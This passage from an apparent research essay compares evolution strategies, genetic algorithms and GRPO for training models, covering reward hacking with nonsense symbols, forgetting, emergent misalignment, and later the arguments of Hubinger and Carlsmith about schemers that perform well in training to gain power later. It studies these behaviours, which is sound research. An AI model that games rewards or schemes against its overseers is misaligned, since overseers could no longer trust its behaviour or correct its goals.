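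When the penalty β was 0 or 0.01, models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by answering with nonsensical symbols. Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking with GRPO at higher penalties or with ES at any setting. The table shows averages and standard deviations over four runs per setting, after 1,000 rounds of training.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
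| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

The averages leave out the runs that hacked, so the first two rows describe only GRPO's better-behaved models.

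Rewards varied much less between ES runs than between GRPO runs, so ES was more consistent in Hebbar and Hubinger's terms. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much, which is the largest GRPO deviation divided by the smallest ES deviation. The comparison least favorable to ES, 0.038 for GRPO against 0.008 for ES, still gives a ratio of almost five. But the runs all started from the same pretrained model, and similar rewards don't guarantee similar behavior on other questions.

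The absence of hacking in the ES runs is limited evidence because the table covers only eight of them. If each run had a 31% chance of hacking, all eight would still avoid it about one time in 20. It is also unclear how much the penalty helped GRPO, because the runs at β = 0.0167 ended further from the original model than the well-behaved runs with no penalty.

Qiu and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that ES favors robust solutions, which would make it less likely to settle on a hack that works only at very precise weights. Another is that the two methods explore differently. GRPO chooses each token partly at random, so it may hit on a symbol that earns a reward and then reinforce it. In the ES, each noisy copy always writes its most probable token, so a hack can earn a reward only if it is some copy's most probable output. The third is that noise in the weights smooths out a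 jagged reward better than noise in the tokens, which they call a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. The other two are also plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Inheritance could also explain the result. The original model answers in words, and small changes to it probably produce shorter answers in words long before they produce strings of symbols. Once the answers are nearly as short as possible, switching to symbols adds little reward. The ES would then have kept the first workable solution it found, and the hack might be just as robust as that solution. Adding noise to one of the hacked GRPO models would help distinguish these explanations. If its noisy copies lost most of their reward, selection would push the ES away from the hack. If they kept it, there would be little selection pressure on an ES that started from the hacked model to move away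 from the hack.

### A long random walk and a short useful step

A model trained by ES can score like one trained by GRPO and still have very different weights. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks with each method, this time without a KL penalty for GRPO. After 100 rounds of ES, the two methods had similar scores on three tasks, including Countdown (75.1% for ES and 74.5% for GRPO). GRPO led on chemistry, 74.9% to 68.1%, but ES overtook it after 300 rounds.

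After training on Countdown, ES had moved the model's parameters a distance of 87.28 from their starting values, and GRPO had moved them 1.00. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all parameters. The two directions of movement were nearly at right angles.

Most of the ES's movement was a random walk. If a parameter has no effect on the score, the scores of the N copies are unrelated to the noise in that parameter, and the score-weighted average of the noise has a variance of 1/N. With a step size of α, each round therefore adds α²/N to the variance of that parameter's position. Over T rounds and d parameters, the expected squared distance is

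α²dT/N.

With α = 0.00075, about 4 billion parameters, 100 rounds and 30 copies, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of 87. It accounts for nearly all of the movement without referring to the task. It also predicts a distance of 173 after training on all four tasks in turn, and Hoy and colleagues measured 173.00.

The model can still learn because the score depends strongly on a few directions. A short movement along those is enough, and random movement in the others has little effect on the task. At a noise size of 0.0015, each noisy copy is about 95 units from the model it came from, so the distance of 87 after 100 rounds puts the trained model no further from its starting point than the first copies were. Those copies must have worked reasonably well for their scores to be informative, so a movement of this size need not do much harm.

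Hoy and colleagues also blended the ES and GRPO models by averaging their weights in different proportions. Accuracy changed smoothly with the proportions, and the blends often did as well as either model or better. On these tasks, no valley of low scores separates the two solutions, so a valley can't explain why either method stayed where it ended. In the earlier example, by contrast, a network halfway between P and T might have neither goal. But Hoy and colleagues tested the blends only for accuracy, not for goals.

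### Changes outside the training task

Parameters that don't matter for the training task may matter for other tasks. Hoy and colleagues measured how much each stage of training changed the model's answers on the trained task and on the three other tasks. The average change on the other tasks, divided by the change on the trained task, was 0.533 for ES and 0.228 for GRPO. With three runs each, the standard deviations were 0.407 and 0.108, so the difference is suggestive but uncertain.

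The effects on other abilities were mixed. Over the four stages, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose slightly to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. ES training on arithmetic and mathematics also raised the model's chemistry score by almost six points before it had been trained on any chemistry problems.

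Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a harsher verdict in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, using either ES or GRPO, and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The ES model had nearly stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually by about 10% from its best value. The GRPO model's accuracy stayed stable. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the model's weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

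Qiu and colleagues found that ES changed the model less than GRPO did. Much of their disagreement with Hoy and colleagues comes from what each group measured. Qiu and colleagues measured KL divergence on a single task, conciseness, and did not test whether the model kept its other abilities. Hoy and colleagues got a similar result when they looked only at Countdown, where ES changed the model's answers by 0.21 and GRPO by 0.38. They found the larger changes under ES on tasks the model was not being trained on.

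Longer training also increases the distance. The random walk continues at the same rate after the score stops improving, so the distance grows by a further 58% between rounds 200 and 500, with almost no gain on the task. Hoy and colleagues saw the same problem in their model, which forgot earlier tasks much more when they trained it for 300 rounds per task instead of 100. According to the formula, a trainer could halve the distance by using four times as many copies per round or by stopping after a quarter of the rounds.

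Model size and the version of GRPO may account for the rest. Abdi and colleagues used a smaller model and compared ES with a version of GRPO that included a KL penalty, which discourages forgetting. In a single run by Hoy and colleagues with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the ES model's Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% during later training, while the GRPO model's stayed at about 40%.

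The quality of the GRPO baseline also affects the comparison on hacking. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, ES scored similarly in the two studies, with 16.8% for Qiu and colleagues and 15.2% for Abdi and colleagues. But GRPO reached at most 14.9% in the first study, across all variants, and 37.6% in the second. Because the results depend this much on how researchers set up GRPO, we should be cautious about treating GRPO's reward hacking as typical.

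Forgetting matters for goals because a goal can also depend on parameters that don't affect the training score. GRPO barely moves most parameters, so an inherited tendency that the task never involves will probably survive. An ES moves them all at random, much as a population drifts between goals that score equally well. Random movement is far more likely to damage a complicated tendency than to build a new one, so inherited goals, good or bad, should erode if training lasts long enough.

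### Tests of goals after ES training

As of October 2026, almost no published work appears to test a language model's goals or alignment after ES training. The conciseness experiment is the main evidence on reward hacking. In their impact statement, Qiu and colleagues argue that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. They did not test this, and the evidence of forgetting gives some reason to expect the opposite.

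Related projects have other aims. Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work by Qiu and colleagues, lists harder reasoning, models' knowledge of their own abilities, low-precision training and theory as directions for follow-up research. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) belongs to the second area. It uses ES because the reward depends on both the model's answer and its separate report of whether it knows the answer. This trains a useful form of honesty, but it doesn't show what else in the model has changed.

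Suitable tests already exist for other kinds of fine-tuning. In 2025, researchers found that after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code, its answers to questions about unrelated subjects sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the coding task before they become misaligned. In its main example, a model trained for 40 steps was misaligned, but one stopped at step 8 performed the task equally well and stayed aligned.

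It is hard to predict how ES would do on the same test. ES tends to find robust solutions, which might keep it from settling on a narrow, harmful change. But its random walk continues after the model has learned the task, which is when the trouble began in this experiment.

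## Evidence on goals and representations in evolved systems

Selection acts on a network's behavior, so it can favor simple behavior without favoring a simple goal or a simple internal structure. Most experiments on evolved systems measure only one of these three kinds of simplicity.

### Simple behavior, simple goals and simple structure

Suppose an agent has to reach a coin in a maze of 10 by 10 squares, where the coin can lie on any square but the walls never move. The agent's goal can be described in three words, "reach the coin". Its behavior takes longer to describe, because it consists of one move for each of the 9,900 combinations of agent and coin positions, and the right move depends on the walls. A wall could stand in any of 180 places between neighboring squares, so describing the behavior takes up to 180 bits for the walls, plus the goal and a rule for finding the shortest route.

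Two agents could make these moves and have very different structures. The first stores a 180-bit map and plans its route. The second stores all 9,900 moves in a table, which takes 19,800 bits at two bits per move. Nobody could tell them apart by watching them in this maze. In a new maze, the first agent would need only a new map to find the coin, while the second would keep following its old table and run into walls. The second agent arguably has no goal representation, because nothing inside it steers toward the coin in situations it never met in training.

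Simple behavior can also leave the goal open, as when a CoinRun agent runs to the wall at the right-hand end.

Random networks are biased toward simple functions, but this bias applies to behavior rather than internal structure. The two maze agents compute the same function in this maze, so a low K(f) would not favor the agent with the map over the one with the table. If selection favors simple structures, it must do so for another reason.

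### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming uses selection to evolve computer programs, which can get longer or shorter as they mutate. The programs tend to keep growing without a matching improvement in score, which researchers call bloat. This suggests that selection doesn't shorten representations by itself, because if it did, programs should shrink once they work.

*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) studied this growth in programs that steer an artificial ant along a winding track of food, the Santa Fe trail. It compared runs with and without selection, using mutation alone to vary the programs, and showed that selection caused the growth.

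They supported this with Price's theorem, which describes how selection changes the average of any trait. If mutation doesn't change length on average, then

change in average length = Cov(length, offspring) / (average offspring),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities rise together. For example, if half the programs have 10 instructions and leave 0.95 offspring each, and the other half have 20 and leave 1.05, the average length rises from 15 to 15.25 in one generation. Programs therefore grow if longer ones leave slightly more offspring.

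*Fitness Causes Bloat* gives one of several proposed explanations for why evolved programs grow longer. It argues that growth is inherent in using a fixed score with programs of variable length. Late in a search, few mutations improve the score, so most surviving offspring do exactly as well as their parents. There are many more long programs than short ones with any given behavior. For example, a program with ten instructions that never run, each of which could be any of four, has about a million equivalent versions. A search that ignores length will therefore drift toward longer programs.

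The volume argument favors simple functions but complex structures, because most of a simple function's volume consists of systems full of unused parts. Guess and Check could therefore favor a simple behavior and still return a program close to the maximum length.

Another proposed reason programs grow is that extra instructions protect the ones that matter from mutation. Suppose each offspring gets one random change and only ten of its instructions matter. In a program of ten instructions, the change always hits one that matters. In a program of 100, it does so only 10% of the time, so the longer program passes on its behavior more reliably. This advantage disappears if the number of mutations rises in proportion to length. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) found in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* that this explanation was incomplete, and they gave more weight to the greater number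 of long programs.

A third possibility is that insertions are safer than deletions. An insertion of any size can be harmless if it lands in code that never runs, but a large deletion is likely to remove code the program needs.

Bloat is good evidence that selection does not automatically shorten structure, but it isn't evidence that goals become more complicated, because an ant's program can grow tenfold while the ant walks the same path.

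### Connection costs and changing tasks

Trainers can make selection favor smaller structures by including size in the score. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that when selection penalizes connections, networks evolve to be modular, with many connections inside each part and few between parts. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that the same penalty also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Networks evolved without the penalty did not become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical. The penalized networks also performed better overall and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy improved adaptability even after Mengistu and colleagues controlled for modularity.

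In these simulations, the trainers supplied the preference for economical wiring. Such a preference can also favor a proxy goal. In the rough model where "go right" (P) needs four connections and "reach the coin" (T) needs seven, T scores 0.05 higher but uses three more connections. A penalty above about 0.017 per connection therefore puts P ahead. If the two goals score equally before the penalty, any penalty favors P. In a large network, however, most of the reduction in the penalty would come from removing connections unrelated to the goal.

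Changing the task can also affect a network's structure, even when selection doesn't penalize size. Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that modular networks evolve when the goal keeps changing but always combines the same subgoals. For example, a circuit might first have to check whether A differs from B *and* C differs from D, and later whether A differs from B *or* C differs from D. A circuit with a separate module for each comparison can adapt by changing only how it combines their results.

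*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that when the goal varied in this way, the simulated networks evolved a module for each subgoal and quickly rewired the connections between modules after each change. When the goal stayed constant, the networks usually became non-modular. Even one that started out modular soon evolved connections that raised its fitness but made it less modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, described in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. The model may also explain why varying goals can greatly speed up evolution.

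The loss of modularity under a constant goal is evidence against lock-in, at least for structure. The modular structure came first, but selection replaced it as soon as a less modular one scored better.

Modularity may also evolve when goals don't vary. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that a network becomes modular when it has to produce a new pattern of gene activity under some conditions and keep an old one under others. In simulations reported in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, adding a second required pattern raised a normalized modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46, with standard deviations of about 1. The increase was larger in networks with fewer connections.

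Other simulations did not reproduce the effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating the target did not increase modularity under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the pattern alternated. That model presented its targets one after another, whereas the earlier specialization model presented them simultaneously. The two models also represented gene activity differently. In nature, one analysis found more modular metabolism in bacteria from more variable habitats, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions that link.

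If these results carry over to agents, moving the coin between levels might favor a structure that keeps navigation separate from the target, as well as giving T a higher score. This is because the agent would need the same skills on every level but a different destination. That structure would make T easier to evolve, along with any other goal that can use the same navigation.

### The same picture from different networks

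In most networks, it is hard to see how the parts combine to produce the behavior. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the center, and returns the pixel's color. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which shows the network's complete behavior. Plotting any internal neuron's activity at every pixel produces a picture too.

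The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next set. An algorithm called NEAT mutated the networks that generated the images, starting with small ones and occasionally adding neurons and connections. No one set a target for the search as a whole, and users often changed direction when something interesting appeared. They found thousands of recognizable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

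Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull image, and the two networks' pictures looked identical.

The networks' internal representations were very different. The evolved network represented left-right symmetry in its early layers and kept it through the later ones. It had only 24 distinct internal patterns, some of which corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. The gradient-trained network had many more patterns, most of them irregular, and seemed not to represent the two halves as symmetric until the output layer.

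Changing one weight at a time showed the same contrast. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to display, but they published the full set. They also analyzed combinations of neurons in the trained network to look for hidden order, and still found disorganization.

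The evolved style is called a unified factored representation because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. In the opposite style, a fractured entangled representation, separate circuits do the same job and changes to one feature disturb others. The map in the maze example resembles the first style, and the table resembles the second.

The comparison rests on a few pictures that people picked from a vast number of shapeless ones. It shows that identical behavior can come from very different internal structures, but not that selection usually produces the tidier one.

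### Optimizer, search path or architecture

Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley suggesting that the difference does not arise because evolution organizes networks better than gradient descent. The original Picbreeder networks came from NEAT, in an open-ended search where people chose images along the way. When NEAT had to reproduce those images as fixed targets, with no human choosing, its networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals.

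Gradient descent can also produce more regular networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw the butterfly and a second to compress the first network's activity patterns. They also rewarded the first network for being easy to compress. Its internal patterns matched the butterfly's symmetry better than those of a network trained on the picture alone. In a separate test on modular division, the method reduced the number of steps a small transformer needed to generalize by a factor of about 12 in the median run, compared with weight decay alone.

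The path of the search is a more plausible cause. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked anything like a skull, and then developed a rough face with eyes and a mouth. Each later feature built on the earlier ones. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture from the start and could learn the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues argue that unifying the halves afterward would be difficult and resource-intensive.

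The skull's symmetry is a simple regularity. If it also appeared early and lasted because later features depended on it, it supports both the view that selection favors what is simple and the view that it favors what is found first. But people did the selecting, and they tend to like symmetry, whereas a score that compares pixels doesn't reward symmetry for its own sake.

A network's wiring also affects how organized its internal patterns are. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the connections of an evolved network, replaced its other weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent. The result was partly organized, with many symmetric internal patterns, but never matched the original. They also found that removing duplicate neurons could shrink a tangled network from 5,477 weights to 343 and make its patterns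 clearer. Three standard pruning methods did not make the patterns clearer at the same size.

Do and colleagues measured organization as the share of nonzero weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognizes the picture. The three standard methods scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while theirs always scored above zero. The measure is imperfect because a weight with no effect on the picture would also count as well organized. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed from picture to picture.

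| Search | What guided it | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT with human users | users' interest | regular, with reused parts |
| NEAT alone | a fixed picture | many more neurons and connections |
| Gradient descent | a fixed picture | disorganized |
| Gradient descent on evolved wiring | a fixed picture | partly organized |
| Gradient descent with a compression reward | a fixed picture and regularity | more regular |

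These comparisons suggest that the optimizer is unlikely to be the only cause, but they do not fully separate the effect of the path from that of the architecture. The path produced the evolved wiring, because NEAT added connections one by one as the picture developed. A cleaner test would let people guide gradient descent through the same kind of open-ended search, but Kumar and colleagues note that no established method does this.

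### What tidy structure implies for goals

A well-organized network can still have the wrong goal. Lehman and Stanley (2026) give a mathematical example in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. On inputs between −1 and 1, the function |x| exactly matches one section of a repeating triangle wave, so a network could represent either one neatly and fit the data perfectly. At x = 2, however, |x| is 2 and the wave is 0. P and T are similarly indistinguishable when the coin is always at the right-hand end, and an agent could represent either one cleanly and compactly.

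A network's organization may affect how easily its goal changes. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on a slightly different function and then on the original again, using only half of the input range, and tested them on the other half. Hand-built networks that encoded the symmetry of |x| in one place forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. Networks from Picbreeder had a similar advantage on images. The advantage depended on the changes being small and compatible, and a slope too far from the original could break even the hand-built networks.

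The same property could make an early goal easier to replace. If an agent stores its target in one place, a single mutation there might redirect all its behavior. An early goal could survive mutation better when several circuits each store a copy of the target and the copies have to match. A mutation will hardly ever change every copy in the same way, as with the duplicated modules in the earlier thought experiment.

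### Agents that inherit what they value

Most evolved networks have no identifiable goal inside them, but the agents Ackley and Littman built in 1991 have one. Each agent inherits two networks from its parent. The action network selects the agent's actions and keeps learning during its life. The evaluation network stays fixed and turns what the agent senses into a single number for how good its situation is. Learning reinforces actions that raise this number, so the evaluation network serves as an innate goal.

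*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilds this world with the full details and code that the original study lacked. The agents live on a 100-by-100 grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, and trees to hide in. They see up to four squares in each direction and sense their own health and energy. The evaluation network has 28 inputs and a single layer, so 28 weights specify everything an agent values.

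The evaluation can only be a proxy for fitness, because an agent cannot sense how many descendants it will have. Even a sensible proxy can lead an agent to learn the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent values only being close to plants. As it approaches one, its evaluation rises, so it learns to keep going. When it eats the plant, the plant disappears and the evaluation drops, so learning discourages eating. Valuing energy as well would fix this, because eating raises energy. Selection on survival would favor that combination, but only once mutation had produced it.

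Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent and measured how long the population lasted, up to a limit of 2,000 steps.

| Neural agents | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and inheritance | 1,075 |
| Learning without inheritance | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Inheritance without learning | 837 |

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they ran no statistical tests. The new results agree on the ranking but suggest that inheritance contributed little. Learning added about 109 steps even when selection could not shape what the agents valued. Inheritance added only 60 more, and without learning it did worse than fixed random weights. Those 60 steps could also have come from better starting behavior, because agents inherit the action network too. Isolating the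 effect of inherited goals would require letting agents inherit only the evaluation network.

Changing the representation made a larger difference. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, agents with both learning and inheritance survived for 1,277 steps on average. Such rules are easier to read in principle, but the study measured survival and did not compare the evolved evaluations with fitness or track them over time. Its limit of 2,000 steps is also too short to tell whether a goal lasts.

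Selection could stop preserving an inherited goal once agents are born with good habits. Learning then has little left to improve, so a mutation that spoils the evaluation network, which encodes the goal, does them little harm. The evaluation could drift while behavior stays good. The altered evaluation would affect behavior again if the environment changed and the agents had to learn again.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, also simulated the evolution of innate evaluations, which they call motivation systems. One example is pain, which leads animals to avoid many things that damage them. Batali and Grundy argue that a motivation system must evolve together with the behaviors it evaluates. On this view, a change in behavior can change which evaluation is useful, so the first useful goal may not remain the best one.

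### Selecting a reward function directly

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for goals by giving the same kind of learning agent many different reward functions and comparing the average fitness each one produced over the agent's lifetime. They did not evolve a population. In one of their grid worlds, fitness counted only the time an agent spent not hungry, but an agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward functions took thirst into account as well as hunger.

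The selected goal was therefore a proxy, and it worked better than rewarding fitness alone because it gave agents useful guidance earlier. If agents could eat while thirsty, the same reward would lead them to drink for no benefit.

Each reward function stayed fixed while its agent learned. The search compared candidates by score, as best-of-n selection does, so a reward function gained nothing from being tried first. The experiment shows that selection can favor a proxy because it scores better, but it doesn't test whether an early proxy survives once mutation produces a better one.

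### The coin test for evolved agents

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have evolved agents that seek something, then moved it to see where the agents go. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test by moving the coin in CoinRun, but their agents and those in later tests learned by gradient descent.

To run this experiment, researchers would train agents with a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy and PPO on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, until all three groups scored equally well. They would then freeze the agents' weights and test them with the coin placed at random. For the genetic algorithm, they should test many members of the population, not only the best-scoring one, because lower-ranked networks may have other goals. For the evolution strategy, they should test the model itself as well as its noisy copies, because training evaluates only the copies.

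The test needs many levels and many independent training runs. In the 2023 version, a trained agent got the coin only 3.6 percentage points more often than a baseline that just moved right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 2,900 levels each for the agent and the baseline. Even if 20 training runs all ended with P, the true share of runs ending with T could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

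Another problem is that some evolved agents may have no goal. A network that always presses "right" and "jump" might do well in training, and it would look exactly like an agent whose goal is to go right. A level where the only way forward starts with a detour to the left could distinguish them. An agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end should take the detour if it is skilled enough, while the other would keep pushing against the obstacle.

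The training levels also have to suit selection. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made a large difference to Langosco and colleagues' agents, but it might have little effect under a genetic algorithm. Suppose a P agent always gets the coin when it is at the right-hand end and misses it 45% of the time when it is elsewhere. Over 30 levels drawn at random from this mix, it has a 76% chance of a perfect score. A T agent would usually tie with it, and selection would not favor T when they tied. Researchers could score every network on a fixed set of levels that includes several with the coin elsewhere, and repeat the experiment with different numbers of those levels. That would show how large T's advantage has to be before selection reliably produces agents that seek the coin.

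## What selection changes in the arguments about misaligned goals

Four well-known arguments predict that training will tend to produce a system with the wrong goal. They were mostly written with gradient descent in mind. Selection-based training searches differently, so an argument can hold for one method but not another. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy (ES), so the comparison relies mostly on how these methods work.

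Several of the arguments concern schemers, which the CoinRun-like example leaves out. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for a system that understands how it is being trained and performs well in order to gain power later. He calls that understanding situational awareness. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, as long as it expects good behavior now to help achieve it.

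CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme. A schemer in their place would collect the coin wherever the developers put it, as would an agent whose goal is "reach the coin" (T). Moving the coin would therefore expose an agent whose goal is "go right" (P) but not a schemer. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard methods, applied to a goal-directed system somewhat better than humans, would produce scheming.

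### An early proxy that plays along

Hubinger's path-dependent argument, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes training so varied that it eventually punishes every flaw in a proxy. "Go right" could not survive such training unless the agent had some other reason to behave well. The argument has four premises:

1. The system picks up proxies early in training.
2. It comes to understand the training process before its proxies are accurate.
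3. A small change then turns a proxy into a long-term goal. This gives the system a reason to do whatever training rewards, so its score jumps.
4. After that, the score no longer depends on what the long-term goal is, so training leaves the goal alone.

The second premise relies on diminishing returns. Once a proxy is roughly right, refining it adds little to the score, while a better understanding of the world keeps helping on hard tasks. Training could instead replace the proxies with a pointer to whatever the system understands its developers to want, but the pointer may also be slightly wrong. Hubinger compares such a system to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a person. Training has to correct such errors one after another, but a schemer immediately acts on everything it knows about what training rewards.

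None of this applies to Guess and Check, because every draw is a finished system. A search could still return a schemer, but the chance is only the share of schemers among the draws that pass.

In a genetic algorithm, proxies that mutation frequently produces will usually appear first, as the first premise requires. The second premise depends on how the algorithm chooses parents. In the Moran process with 1,000 networks, a mutation that adds 5% to fitness is about 30 times as likely to take over as one that adds 0.1%, so small refinements to a proxy spread slowly, as Hubinger expects. If only the top 20 networks reproduce and scores are exact, both mutations take over, in an order that depends on how often each one arises. The population could then perfect its proxies before any network understood its training.

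When selection starts from a pretrained language model, gradient descent has already supplied much of what the second premise requires. Hubinger notes that language models learn many facts about training because they have to predict text about machine learning. Carlsmith treats situational awareness as a separate step, since a model can know how training works without recognizing that it is in training. But in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of the same report, he suggests that a capable pretrained model may already be close to situational awareness.

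Selection weakens the fourth premise most. When a goal has no effect on the score, gradient descent gets no signal to change it, except from penalties such as weight decay, but mutation can still change it. If one mutation in 10,000 swaps one long-term goal for another that scores equally well, drift replaces the population's goal about once every 10,000 generations. The networks would keep doing what training rewards, but to serve a different goal each time. Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility under gradient descent, in which a schemer's goal "floats around" after the scheming starts.

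An ES also keeps moving parameters that don't affect the score. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, such a parameter typically moved about 0.0014 in 100 rounds, slightly less than the noise added to each copy. A goal that survives one perturbation would probably survive that much movement. After 10,000 rounds, the parameter would have moved ten times as far.

This also weakens one motive for scheming, stopping training from changing the system's goal. In a genetic algorithm, good behavior gets a network more offspring but does not protect them from mutation. Elitism is a partial exception because it preserves one exact copy of the best network. A system might scheme for other reasons, such as valuing its own survival even if its goals change, but Carlsmith notes that several of these require more specific goals.

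Carlsmith also describes a version of the story that doesn't depend on the third premise. In this version, a long-term goal arises early because it happens to correlate with high reward, and it leads to scheming once the system understands its situation. He takes this version seriously, but considers the appearance of a suitable long-term goal one of its weaker parts.

Developers could try to remove misaligned goals before the system becomes aware of its training, when it would still pursue them openly and lose reward. That should work with selection too, because networks that lose reward leave fewer offspring. But developers may not think of every such goal, or know when the system becomes aware.

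### The simplicity of a deceptive goal

Hubinger's other argument assumes low path dependence and a bias toward simplicity. Hubinger divides a system into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. Every system that does well on a hard task needs roughly the same world model and much the same ability to plan, so the difference in complexity between such systems comes from their objectives.

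An aligned system's goal has to specify what the developers want, or at least point to it accurately, but a deceptive system can have any simple long-term objective, such as collecting gold coins, and work out what the developers want. The more complicated the developers' wishes are, the greater the deceptive system's advantage.

Hubinger measures this advantage in bits and says it could be 10 or 10,000. If each additional bit halves the volume, about one successful Guess and Check search in 1,000 would return an aligned system when the gap is 10 bits, and about one in 10³⁰¹⁰ when it is 10,000 bits.

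A listener objected that a deceptive system needs additional parts because it has to represent its own goal, the training process and the reasoning that connects them. In particular, it needs a pointer to the training objective to pursue that objective as a means to its own goal. Hubinger replied that this takes more computation but not necessarily more weights. Each time it runs, the system can work out what training rewards, using knowledge that any competent system would have.

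But an aligned system could use the same knowledge. If the world model already contains a concept of what training rewards, the aligned objective can be a short pointer to that concept. Carlsmith argues that schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer's goal can be simpler only by having a shorter pointer. Picking out any one of a million stored concepts takes about 20 bits, so the difference would be at most about 20 bits.

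Hubinger replied in later discussion that the simplest world model might not store such concepts at all. It might contain little more than the laws of physics, with the system working out everything else at run time. In that case, a deceptive system would derive the training objective while working out how to pursue its own goal, whereas an aligned system would need the objective written into its weights.

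That answer works better for random search from scratch than for selection applied to a pretrained model, which already stores many concepts. The gap in a pretrained model is probably closer to 20 bits than to 10,000, although the pointer could still pick out a slightly wrong concept.

Deceptive systems also need extra reasoning to work out how to behave. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the advantage of their simpler goals. Under Guess and Check, the extra reasoning doesn't matter if the system still passes. In a population, however, even a small loss of fitness adds up. According to the long-run formula for volume and fitness, a 1% loss offsets a simplicity advantage of about 14 bits in a population of 1,000 and about 14,000 bits in a population of a million. But the formula assumes unlimited time, and an aligned goal 10,000 bits rarer would almost never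 arise for selection to favor.

Developers could put deceptive reasoning at a greater disadvantage by giving systems less time to respond. Hubinger doubts that a strong preference for speed is practical, because systems limited to very little computation tend to generalize badly. In a translation experiment he cites, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

With an ES, the outcome depends on which objective survives noise better. Suppose scheming requires five extra steps of reasoning, and noise disrupts each step 5% of the time. The reasoning would then fail in about 23% of copies, and selection would work strongly against scheming. But those steps might also be part of the planning that every competent system does, in which case an aligned system would fail just as often.

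### The first adequate solution

In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even intense training on an exact loss function does not produce a system that keeps pursuing that loss function in new situations. He expects the first adequate solutions that a realistic search finds to pursue something else. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but people do not generally make that their goal.

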